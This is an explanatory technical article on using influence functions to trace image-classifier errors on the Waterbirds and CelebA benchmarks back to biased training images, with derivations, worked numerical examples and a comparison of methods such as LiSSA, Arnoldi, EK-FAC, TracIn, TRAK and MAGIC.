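# Using influence functions to diagnose dataset bias in image classifiers

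## Dataset bias and the question influence functions answer

An influence function is a statistical tool that estimates how a trained model would behave if one of its training examples had been absent or been weighted slightly more or less. Applied to an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, it traces a prediction back to particular training pictures. People use it to diagnose dataset bias, meaning flaws in the training pictures that leave a classifier accurate on average but unreliable on certain kinds of image.

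### What a classifier learns from a biased dataset

Much of the research relies on two benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, and usually uses the versions from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of the photographs in CUB, a collection sorted by species, and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or forest. The classifier has to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all other birds), and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. CelebA is an older collection of celebrity portraits. The classifier has to tell whether the person has blond hair, and the attribute that can mislead it is gender, which the dataset records as male or female.

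A group is the set of images that share a class label and an attribute, so each benchmark has four groups. The Waterbirds counts below come from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), and the CelebA counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021).

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
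|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Women, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Men, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% |

The largest group in Waterbirds is landbirds on land, but both Idrissi and colleagues and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list it as waterbirds on water. The group names are therefore worth checking when looking up the counts elsewhere.

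The link between scenery and bird is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A classifier that looked only at the scenery would get 95% of the Waterbirds training images right. The CelebA correlation is more one-sided. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so being male is strong evidence against blond hair, but knowing that someone is female doesn't help much in predicting hair color.

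Researchers call images that follow the spurious correlation "bias-aligned" and images that break it "bias-conflicting." In an example from *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022), most frog pictures show a swamp, so a frog in a swamp is bias-aligned and a frog on a beach is bias-conflicting. Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) define the terms formally in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* by splitting an image into a task signal s, a bias attribute b and everything else. Each class y has a signal s_y and an attribute b_y that usually accompanies it, and an image is bias-aligned when it has both. The definition fits Waterbirds well but CelebA only in part. CelebA's non-blond portraits divide almost evenly between women and men, so blond men are the only group that clearly breaks a pattern.

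Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the whole training set. The loss measures how badly the classifier does on one image, and is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Since 56 images out of 4,795 have little effect on the average, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the classifier is least accurate. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA.

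The same networks classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's *training* images correctly. They had fitted these exceptions individually without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Idrissi and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small artificial problem with one spurious feature, one reliable feature and 1,200 noise features. A model trained in the ordinary way used the spurious feature to separate the large groups and the noise to memorise the small ones.

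Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained on Waterbirds does learn what a waterbird looks like. Their ordinarily trained network scored 73.8% on the worst group, and 93.7% when they replaced the scenery in the test images with plain grey. When they trained on a version with no bias-conflicting images, the two scores were 38.4% and 94%. The network had learned the bird nearly as well as one trained without the correlation, but its final layer, which combines the learned features into a decision, gave the scenery too much weight.

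The benchmark remains hard years after these results. In June 2026 Roder and Schweighofer reported 74.9% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on Waterbirds. They also tested large general-purpose models without training them on the task. CLIP, which matches images to text, reached 31.5%, the segmentation model SAM 3 38.0%, and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL 70.6% with a prompt to ignore the background.

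Baseline accuracy varies considerably between papers. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) report a worst-group accuracy of 57.9% in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*. Idrissi and colleagues report 85.5%, after tuning the training settings and choosing the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation images. A remedy's score is therefore hard to interpret without the ordinary-training score from the same experiment.

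### Four faults that look alike from outside

A low score on one group can have several causes, and they call for different repairs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate some of them with Bayes' rule. Write c for the core features of an image x (the bird), a for the attribute (the scenery) and y for the label. Then

P(y | x) = (P(c | y) / P(c)) × (P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)) × P(y).

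The factor containing c alone is the legitimate evidence. A spurious correlation inflates the factor containing a, so seeing water raises the probability of "waterbird" whatever the bird looks like.

Either a class or an attribute can be under-represented. If a class is rare, P(y) is low and the classifier is less likely to predict it. If an attribute is rare, the factor containing a is small for images that have it, and the classifier is less confident about them. In the extreme case, the attribute never occurs in training. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as combining a spurious correlation with a rare attribute and a rare class (23% of its images are waterbirds), and CelebA as combining a spurious correlation with a rare class (15% are blond). A poor result on waterbirds on land therefore does not by itself identify the cause, since 56 images would be few even without the correlation.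 In the grey-background test, accuracy recovered without any extra training images, which points to the correlation as the main cause.

Systematic mislabelling means that some groups are mislabelled more often than others. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, attribute it to scarce resources or annotators' biases. They simulated it by relabelling 20% of the handwritten nines in a digit dataset as fours, and by marking as clear 20% of the chest X-rays that showed fluid around the lungs. Benchmarks also contain real label errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) puts the error rate in CUB at about 4%. Waterbirds derives its labels from CUB's species, so it inherits errors that label a gull as a sparrow, but not those that confuse two kinds of gull. This may be why *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning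 with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also tests its method on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

Mislabelled images and bias-conflicting images are easy to confuse because both are rare and both contradict what the classifier has mostly learned. Jung and colleagues point out that a gull photographed in a desert still shares features with other gulls, while an image with a wrong label conflicts with the learned features outright. A mislabelled image should be relabelled or dropped, but dropping the desert gull makes the bias worse because it is the most useful picture in its class.

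A classifier can confuse similar classes even when no training image has a wrong label or a misleading attribute. Jørgensen and colleagues show a handwritten four that their network classified as a two. The training images with the most influence on this mistake included six twos of similar shape, which contributed to it, and three fours, which counteracted it. Those twos are sound training examples, and deleting them might correct this prediction but would presumably make the network worse at recognizing other twos.

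### The standard remedies

Researchers usually compare any new correction with these:

- Data balancing discards images from the larger groups or classes until all are the same size, or draws the smaller ones more often during training.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss.
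- Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Just Train Twice*, trains one model briefly, then trains another on a dataset that repeats the images the first one got wrong.
- Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps the trained network and refits only its final layer on a small set in which all groups are equally large.

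Group DRO and balancing by group require a group label on every training image. Just Train Twice and DFR, in their usual form, need group labels only on a smaller validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose among trained models without group labels on the validation images, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, averaged over two image and two text benchmarks. All these methods therefore depend on someone having named the troublesome attribute beforehand. They also don't show which training images caused a particular mistake. Just Train Twice does pick out individual images, but it picks those the model gets wrong, and the images that cause an error are often ones the model gets right.

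### What if this image had not been there?

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a model's predictions would change without a given training point. The direct way to find out for an image classifier is to delete a training image, retrain, and compare the predictions. Doing this for every training image would take 4,795 training runs for Waterbirds and 162,770 for CelebA. Influence functions estimate these changes from the already trained model.

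Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far an estimate depends on individual or faulty observations. Jørgensen and colleagues credit Frank Hampel's 1974 work. Koh and Liang point to related ideas in Jaeckel's 1972 "infinitesimal jackknife" and in Cook's regression diagnostics from 1977 on. The early experiments were small; one from 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang added a way to compute influence for modern classifiers, along with evidence that it stays informative when the theory's assumptions fail.

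Koh and Liang used influence functions to diagnose dataset bias in hospital records rather than images. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the training data so that 3 of the remaining 4 were readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. Its weights did not clearly show why, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a child. But when they computed influence scores for one of the misclassified children, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

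### Deriving the influence score

Let z₁ to zₙ be the training images with their labels, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on image z when the classifier has weights θ. Training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise

J(θ) = (1/n) × (L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)) + penalty,

where the penalty is an optional term that discourages large weights. Two kinds of derivative come in. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and so gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ̂. It describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights.

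If one training image, z′, gets a little extra weight ε, the best model weights shift to θ̂(ε), which minimises J(θ) + εL(z′, θ). Setting ε to −1/n cancels the image's share of the average, which amounts to removing the image from the training set.

At a minimum every slope is zero, so

∇J(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z′, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, which means that the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 the first term contributes H times the rate at which the weights move, and the second contributes ∇L(z′, θ̂). (The second term has another piece, which still carries the factor ε and so vanishes.) Therefore

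H × dθ̂/dε = −∇L(z′, θ̂), or dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z′, θ̂).

Giving z′ more weight moves the classifier in a direction that lowers the loss on z′. The classifier moves furthest in directions where the training loss is flat, because moving that way adds little to the total loss on the other images.

What matters for diagnosis is the effect on a test image z. By the chain rule, the loss on z changes at the rate

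dL(z, θ̂(ε))/dε = −∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z′, θ̂).

Removal corresponds to ε = −1/n, so multiplying by −1/n gives the estimated change in test loss. The two minus signs cancel, which suggests defining the influence score without one:

s(z′, z) = ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z′, θ̂).

The score divided by n estimates how much the loss on z rises when z′ is removed from the training set. A positive score means the training image helps the prediction, and a negative score means the image harms it.

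Koh and Liang use the opposite sign. Their basic quantity is the effect of *adding* weight to a training image, so it keeps the minus sign and a positive value marks a harmful image. Jørgensen and colleagues follow them, although the formula for the weights in their derivation lacks its minus sign. Jung and colleagues write the score without the minus sign, and Jain and colleagues, who use a related method, also give helpful images positive values. Computing the score of a training image on itself is a quick way to check which sign unfamiliar code uses. When H is positive definite, as it is at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, the formula above gives a positive self-score, or zero if the gradient is zero.

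The inverse Hessian is the hardest part to compute. Koh and Liang tested the effect of dropping it and comparing only gradients, using a model that told handwritten ones from sevens. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every image of the other digit appeared harmful. Including H⁻¹ showed that many of the harmful images shared the test image's label. Diagnosing a spurious correlation depends on finding such images, because the harm comes from correctly labelled pictures of the same class. The derivation assumes a smooth loss and weights exactly at a unique minimum. Deep networks do not meet these conditions, so in practice people approximate H.

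### A worked example with ten images

The calculation is small enough to do by hand if an image has only two features, shape and background. Take ten training images of one class, all with target 1. Nine are bias-aligned, with features (0.5, 1), and one is bias-conflicting, with features (0.5, −1). The classifier multiplies the features by weights w and adds them up; a result above zero means this class. Training minimises one tenth of the sum of half the squared errors, plus 0.25|w|². Here L is half the squared error alone, and the penalty enters only through H. (Koh and Liang fold the penalty into L, which would give slightly different numbers.)

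The Hessian has rows (0.75, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.5), and the minimum is at weights of about (0.446, 0.415). The background gets nearly as much weight as the shape. A bias-aligned image scores 0.64, which is correct by a comfortable margin. A new test image with features (0.5, −1), such as a waterbird in a forest, scores 0.446 × 0.5 − 0.415 = −0.19, so the classifier gets it wrong.

The gradient of half the squared error is the error (score minus target) times the features. For the test image, this gradient is (−0.596, 1.192), and multiplying it by H⁻¹ gives (−1.420, 1.173). A bias-aligned training image has the gradient (−0.181, −0.363). Its influence on the test image is the dot product of that gradient with (−1.420, 1.173), which is −0.168. The shape feature contributes about +0.258 and the background about −0.426, so the aligned image helps through shape, but the harm through the background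 outweighs it. The bias-conflicting training image has the same features as the test image. Both of its contributions are positive, and its influence is +2.244.

Removing one aligned image should therefore change the test loss by −0.168/10, or −0.0168. Refitting the weights on the other nine images, while keeping the factor of one tenth so that the penalty's relative strength doesn't change, gives −0.0180. For the bias-conflicting image, the estimate is +0.224 and refitting gives +0.292. Both estimates have the right sign but are too small in magnitude, by about 7% for the aligned image and 23% for the far more influential conflicting one.

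The nine aligned images are correctly labelled, and each does little harm on its own. Removing one still leaves the test image with a score of −0.18. Refitting shows that seven of the nine must be removed before the score rises above zero, and the influence estimate is less reliable for removing that many images at once because it is based on infinitely small changes.

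## Computing influence scores for an image classifier

The Hessian in the ten-image example had four entries. An image network with millions of weights has a Hessian with trillions of entries, so nobody evaluates ∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z′) as written. The methods in use differ mainly in what they replace H⁻¹ with, but a few other decisions come before choosing that replacement.

### Checkpoint and layers

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights. The final checkpoint is the obvious choice because it belongs to the classifier whose mistakes need explaining. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa et al., 2021) points out that published models usually come without earlier checkpoints, so the final one is often the only one available. But a network that has fitted nearly every training image has gradients close to zero on nearly all of them, so the scores depend on small leftover errors.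 This is one reason to use an early checkpoint when looking for bias-conflicting images. With any checkpoint, batch normalisation should use its stored statistics, because otherwise an image's gradient depends on the other images in its batch.

The gradient can include the parameters of every layer or only some. Removing a training image changes both the features the network extracts and the way the final layer combines them, and last-layer gradients capture only the second effect. Koh and Liang used only the last layer when they studied Inception, a large image network, on pictures of dogs and fish. They froze everything below the top layer, which left a logistic regression on fixed inputs. In Waterbirds, the network had learned the bird's features but its final layer gave too much weight to the scenery. For a bias like that, last-layer gradients may well capture most of the relevant effect.

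Using only the last layer is riskier for images the network has memorised. Schioppa and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made self-influence estimates for a ResNet-50 worse, perhaps because the network had memorised the difficult images in earlier layers. Their own results were mixed. Using only the last three decoder layers of a translation model made it much harder to find corrupted training examples. But for an image Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, including more layers made the search for wrong labels slightly worse.

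### The last-layer score by hand

Let x be the features that enter the final layer (512 numbers in a ResNet-18), p the predicted probabilities and y the label, written as a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw score of class c is p_c − y_c. That raw score depends on the weight W_cj through the feature x_j, so the slope with respect to the weight is (p_c − y_c)x_j. Multiplying matching slopes for two images and adding them up gives

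∇L(z)ᵀ∇L(z′) = Σ_c Σ_j (p_c − y_c)(p′_c − y′_c) x_j x′_j = (y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′.

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) uses this factorisation to explain which test images end up with similar scores. The product xᵀx′ is large when the network represents the two images similarly. The other factor is large when the network makes errors on both. With two classes, this factor is 2ee′ when the labels match and −2ee′ when they differ, where e and e′ are the probabilities the network gives to the wrong class for each image.

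In this invented example, a network has four final features, for waterbird shape, landbird shape, water and land. The test image is a waterbird on land with features (1, 0, 0, 2), and the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.8.

| Training image | Features | e′ | Error factor | xᵀx′ | Gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 0.40 | +0.64 | 5 | +3.20 |
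| Waterbird on water | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 0.02 | +0.032 | 1 | +0.032 |
| Landbird on land | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0.05 | −0.08 | 4 | −0.32 |
| Landbird on water | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 0.30 | −0.48 | 0 | 0 |

The landbird on land is a tenth as harmful as the other waterbird on land is helpful, but Waterbirds has 3,498 training images of landbirds on land and only 56 of waterbirds on land. The waterbird on water scores as slightly helpful, although images like it taught the network to look for water. A plain gradient product cannot score it as harmful, because a ResNet's final features are averages of numbers that are never negative. The product xᵀx′ is therefore never negative either, so every training image with the test image's label appears helpful. The same happened with Koh and Liang's handwritten digits, because pixel values are never negative.

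The inverse Hessian removes this limitation. In Koh and Liang's formula for two-class logistic regression, xᵀA⁻¹x′ replaces xᵀx′, where A is the average of xxᵀ over the training images, weighted by p(1 − p). Suppose two features usually rise together, so that A has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). For two images with features (1, 2) and (2, 1), xᵀx′ is 4, but xᵀA⁻¹x′ is −2.6 because the images depart from the usual pattern in opposite directions. If they share a label, giving one more weight in training therefore raises the model's loss on the other.

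### Loss, margin or the average over a group

The influence score defined so far explains the loss on one image. Many recent methods instead explain the margin, f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) prefer the margin because its response to the choice of training images is more nearly linear, which makes it safer to add up the scores of several images.

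The loss equals log(1 + e^(−f)), where f is the margin, so its gradient is −(1 − p) times the gradient of the margin, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. For a single test image, switching between loss and margin multiplies every score by the same number and doesn't change their ranking. It does change averages over a group of test images, because an average of loss scores gives most weight to the images the classifier gets badly wrong, while an average of margin scores counts a confidently correct image as much as a failure.

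Diagnosing bias often calls for averaging scores over many test images. Jain and colleagues average margin scores within each group, and Jørgensen and colleagues average over all misclassified test images. Because the score is linear in the test gradient, one can average the gradients first and do the computationally heavy step once for the whole group. Mistakes with different causes can cancel out in the average, so it can help to cluster them first.

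### Why the full Hessian is out of reach

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has about 121 trillion entries. At four bytes each, they would take up 484 terabytes, or about half that if one stores only one triangle of the symmetric matrix. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n images and p weights. For a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, the p³ term alone is about 1.3 × 10²¹.

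With two classes, the last layer has only 1,026 weights, including the biases, and its Hessian fits in about 4 megabytes. Jørgensen and colleagues computed it in full for their chest X-ray network. Some damping, meaning a small number added to the diagonal, is still needed because shifting both classes' scores by the same amount changes no prediction, so the loss is exactly flat in some directions.

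### Solving for one test image at a time

H⁻¹ appears in the score only in the product H⁻¹v, where v is the test gradient. Koh and Liang compute this vector once, without forming H, and then take its dot product with each training gradient. Multiplying H by a vector gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along that vector. Automatic differentiation can find this with about as much computation as a gradient takes.

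There are two ways to get from such products to H⁻¹v. Conjugate gradients searches for the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, whose minimum is at t = H⁻¹v. Each iteration goes through all the training images. The stochastic method, usually called LiSSA, uses the series H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …, which converges if the loss is scaled so that the eigenvalues of H, its curvatures along its principal directions, lie between 0 and 1. It starts from v and repeats

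new estimate = v + (I − H) × old estimate,

using the Hessian of one randomly drawn training image each time. For a digit classifier with 55,000 training images, Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps and averaged ten repeats, which is fewer Hessian products than one pass through the data.

Stopping the series early makes the result less accurate in flat directions. After j steps, the series recovers a fraction 1 − (1 − λ)^(j+1) of the exact solution along a direction with eigenvalue λ. With 5,000 steps, that is over 99% for λ = 0.001 but only 39% for λ = 0.0001. A network that has not converged to a minimum can also have negative eigenvalues, for which the series diverges. Koh and Liang added damping of 0.01 to a small convolutional network for this reason. Damping makes the problem solvable but also shrinks the contribution of every direction flatter than the damping value.

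LiSSA is slow when there are many test images, because each needs its own solve. Park and colleagues put the time to score CIFAR-10's test set at 20,000 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, or about two minutes per image. They used only the last layer because the method diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. A single group average, though, needs only one solve.

### Diagonal and low-rank Hessians

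Keeping only the diagonal of the Hessian reduces it from p² numbers to p, so inverting it requires only division. Jørgensen and colleagues used this approximation for a three-layer digit network. The approximation discards every interaction between weights, including the information that two features usually occur together, which is what makes a correlation spurious.

Schioppa and colleagues keep the interactions but only along the steepest directions, which they find with the Arnoldi iteration. Starting from a random vector v, it computes Hv, H²v and so on for about 200 steps, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. Within the space these vectors span, the Hessian H becomes a small matrix whose eigenvalues are easy to compute. The method keeps the few eigenvalues largest in absolute value, projects every gradient onto the matching directions, and divides each component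 by its eigenvalue. The slow part, which runs once per network, took 15 hours on a four-core TPU (a Google machine-learning chip) for an image Transformer with 300 million weights.

After its set-up, Arnoldi computes influence scores quickly. On a digit-classification network with 800,000 weights, it took 1.9 seconds to compute self-influence scores using 100 directions, while LiSSA took 4,900 seconds. The Arnoldi set-up took about six minutes for ten directions. The two methods were about equally good at identifying wrong labels.

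The objection to Arnoldi, noted in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is that it keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues of H, which have the smallest eigenvalues of H⁻¹ and so count least in the exact formula. Schioppa and colleagues reply that any estimate of the Hessian is noisy, and that this noise gives H⁻¹v a variance proportional to 1/λ² along a direction with eigenvalue λ, so the flattest directions are the least reliable. On a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian, Arnoldi with enough directions found wrong labels better than the exact Hessian did, because the exact Hessian had eigenvalues close to zero.

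For bias diagnosis the objection still has some force. In the ten-image example, nine images had features (0.5, 1) and one had (0.5, −1). Here are the influence scores of one aligned image and of the conflicting image on the misclassified test image, under different versions of the Hessian:

| Hessian used | One aligned image | Conflicting image |
|---|---|---|
| Full | −0.168 | +2.244 |
| Diagonal only | −0.144 | +1.420 |
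| Largest eigenvalue only | −0.207 | +0.439 |
| None (plain gradient product) | −0.324 | +1.775 |

Keeping only one of the two directions preserves the sign of every influence score but removes 80% of the conflicting image's influence. The nine common images lie along the steep direction, and the rare image differs from them mostly along the flat one. Keeping one direction of two is an extreme case, but anyone using a low-rank Hessian to find rare images should check that the ranking stays stable as the number of directions increases.

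### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and keeps all its directions. As in the last-layer derivation, the gradient of any linear layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the slopes of the loss at its outputs. If the two varied independently, the layer's curvature would factor into one small matrix for each, and inverting those would give the inverse of the full matrix. EK-FAC uses this factorization to find the principal directions, then measures the actual curvature along each, which corrects part of the error from assuming independence.

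The two factors are much smaller than the Hessian block they replace. One of ResNet-18's biggest convolutional layers has 4,608 inputs per output position and 512 output channels, so about 2.4 million weights. Its block of the Hessian would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two factors have 21.5 million in total. EK-FAC discards the interactions between layers.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) is a recent guide to working settings. It applies the software package kronfluence to the convolutional and linear layers of a ResNet-9, with damping of 10⁻⁸, and averages over up to 30 trained networks. When estimating the factors, it samples labels from the network's own predictions instead of using the true ones. This makes the averaged gradient products match a version of the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues,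 and avoids the near-zero gradients that the true labels produce once the network has fitted them.

### TracIn

Pruthi and colleagues proposed TracIn in 2020 as a way to do without the Hessian. A training step on image z′ with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L(z′), which lowers the loss on z by about η∇L(z)ᵀ∇L(z′). Adding this up over saved checkpoints gives

TracIn(z′, z) = Σ_t η_t ∇L(z, θ_t)ᵀ∇L(z′, θ_t).

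A positive TracIn value means an image is helpful, as with the influence score. TracIn requires one pass of gradients per checkpoint. On Schioppa and colleagues' digit network, TracIn with ten checkpoints took 42 seconds and found wrong labels better than any other method they tried.

Finding wrong labels is an easy test, however. TracIn adds up each training image's effect on the loss at the time, but doesn't account for how later training would have made up for the image's absence. When applied only to last-layer gradients, it also has the problem shown in the numerical case above, so it scores every training image with the test image's label as helpful. This version is therefore a poor choice for finding the bias-aligned images in that class.

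### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel answers the removal question by brute force. Ilyas and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2022, train many networks on random halves of the training set and record each network's margin on the test image. They then fit a linear regression with one coefficient βᵢ per training image, choosing the coefficients that minimise

(1/m) × Σ_j (sum of βᵢ over the images in subset j − margin after training on subset j)² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|.

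The last term pushes most coefficients to zero, which is appropriate because a typical prediction depends on only a few training images. The coefficient βᵢ estimates the gain in margin from including image i. This estimate uses no derivatives, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the loss. The same networks can be used for every test image, but the method requires a great many of them. The CIFAR-10 experiments used up to 300,000.

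TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, approximates that regression from a handful of networks. It works in five steps:

1. Replace the network by its linear approximation around the trained weights. The margin then behaves like that of a logistic regression whose inputs are the margin gradients ∇f.
2. Shrink each gradient from p numbers to k by multiplying it by a random matrix P, so that φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z). Random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, and the scores depend on nothing else.
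3. Apply the standard formula for leaving one example out of a logistic regression, dropping two terms that made little difference in tests.
4. Repeat with several networks, each trained on a random half of the data, and average.
5. If there are many classes, pull all scores towards zero by a fixed amount, so that small ones vanish.

For one network, the score of training image i on test image z is

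τ(z)ᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(zᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ),

where Φ has one row φ(zⱼ) for each training image and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct class of image i. This has the form of an influence score, with ΦᵀΦ in the Hessian's place. Jain and colleagues print the last factor with the test image's probability instead. Park and colleagues' derivation needs the training image's, and the difference affects the ranking, because a training image the network already fits perfectly should get a score near zero.

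Averaging across networks matters because training is random. Vary and colleagues estimate that, for a typical CIFAR-10 test image, the random seed causes about 3.4 times as much variance in the margin as the choice of which half of the training set is used. Scores from a single network therefore partly reflect the randomness of its training. TRAK averages the (1 − pᵢ) terms and the rest of the formula separately across networks, then multiplies the two averages.

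Park and colleagues used a projection size k of 20,000 for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet, and found that increasing k past a certain point made the scores worse. Those values would not work for Waterbirds without damping, because it has only 4,795 training images and ΦᵀΦ has no inverse once k exceeds that number. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, too small a k can hide influential images altogether. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error, while the linear approximation adds a good deal but still separates highly influential images from unimportant ones. The paper's proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes most image networks.

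Park and colleagues timed the methods on a single A100, including the time to train the networks:

| Dataset and network | TRAK | Datamodels | LiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 20 networks, 20 minutes | 5,000 networks, 2,500 minutes | 1 network, 20,000 minutes |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 100 networks, 2,920 minutes | 30,000 networks, 525,000 minutes | 20 networks, over 100,000 minutes |

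On ImageNet, computing the scores takes two days with TRAK and a year with datamodels. With these amounts of compute, TRAK's scores also predicted the retrained networks' outputs better than those of the other two methods.

### Differentiating through the training run

The most accurate method for a particular network is now MAGIC, from April 2025. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, drop the assumption that training ends at a minimum and differentiate the test loss through every training step, back to the weight on each training image. For plain gradient descent the influence of image i becomes

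Σ_t η_t × (sensitivity of the final test loss to the weights just after step t)ᵀ∇L(zᵢ, θ_t),

summed over the steps whose batch contained the image. (Ilyas and Engstrom's own quantity has the opposite sign, because it measures the effect of adding weight.) The formula resembles TracIn's, except that TracIn uses the test gradient at step t where MAGIC uses the sensitivity of the final loss, which accounts for all the training still to come.

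Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by dropping random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retraining a ResNet-9. MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method they tested.

MAGIC also requires more of the user, who needs the training code with the random seed and image order fixed. It therefore can't be applied to a downloaded classifier. Training must also be smooth, so that a small change in an image's weight has a steady, predictable effect. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth and need modifying first. Each test quantity requires its own backward pass through training, called a replay, which takes about as much compute as training the network. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the replay technique, reports using it on models of up to 2 billion parameters.

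That much computation is prohibitive for thousands of separate test images but modest for a few groups. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) points out that one replay can score any weighted combination of test images. The average loss on images of waterbirds on land therefore takes one replay, and all four Waterbirds groups take four. For people who need scores for each image, the paper offers two algorithms that estimate the full table from a limited number of replays, each paired with a forward pass of derivatives through training. MAGE is designed to reproduce the scores themselves, and SPELL is designed to predict how retrained networks would behave. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-9, both outperformed the methods they were designed to replace.

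### Storing and searching the scores

One full gradient of a ResNet-18 takes 44 megabytes, so storing one for each of CelebA's 162,770 training images would take about 7 terabytes. Projected to 4,096 numbers each, the gradients fit in 2.7 gigabytes. A random projection matrix of 11 million by 15,000 entries would itself occupy 660 gigabytes, so Park and colleagues' software generates the entries as needed instead of storing them.

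With Arnoldi, one can divide each component of a projected gradient by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that the score is the dot product of two short vectors. This requires positive eigenvalues, and Schioppa and colleagues discarded the negative ones for their image Transformer. At 100 numbers per image, the vectors for CelebA's training set take up 65 megabytes, and one matrix multiplication scores a test image against every training image. Wang and colleagues cluster such vectors, which they call influence embeddings.

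For a bias diagnosis, it's worth keeping both ends of each ranking, since the harmful images are at the negative end. Some software saves time by scoring only the training images that most resemble the test image. This is a bad idea here because the nearest neighbours of a waterbird on land may well be other birds on land, and the search would then miss the waterbirds on water.

### Choosing a method

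EK-FAC is a sensible default for a single existing network, and TRAK is better when ten or more networks can be trained. MAGIC is worth the effort when the question concerns a few groups and the training run can be repeated exactly.

| Situation | Method | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first look, or features known to be sound | Full Hessian of the last layer | One pass of gradients | Changes to the features |
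| One network, one image or group to explain | Conjugate gradients or LiSSA | Up to thousands of Hessian products per question | Some of the flat directions |
| One network, many test images | EK-FAC | Fitting two matrices per layer, then one pass of gradients | Interactions between layers |
| Hundreds of millions of weights, scores needed as short vectors | Arnoldi | About 200 Hessian products, once | All but the steepest directions |
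| Saved checkpoints, search for wrong labels | TracIn | One pass of gradients per checkpoint | Curvature and later training |
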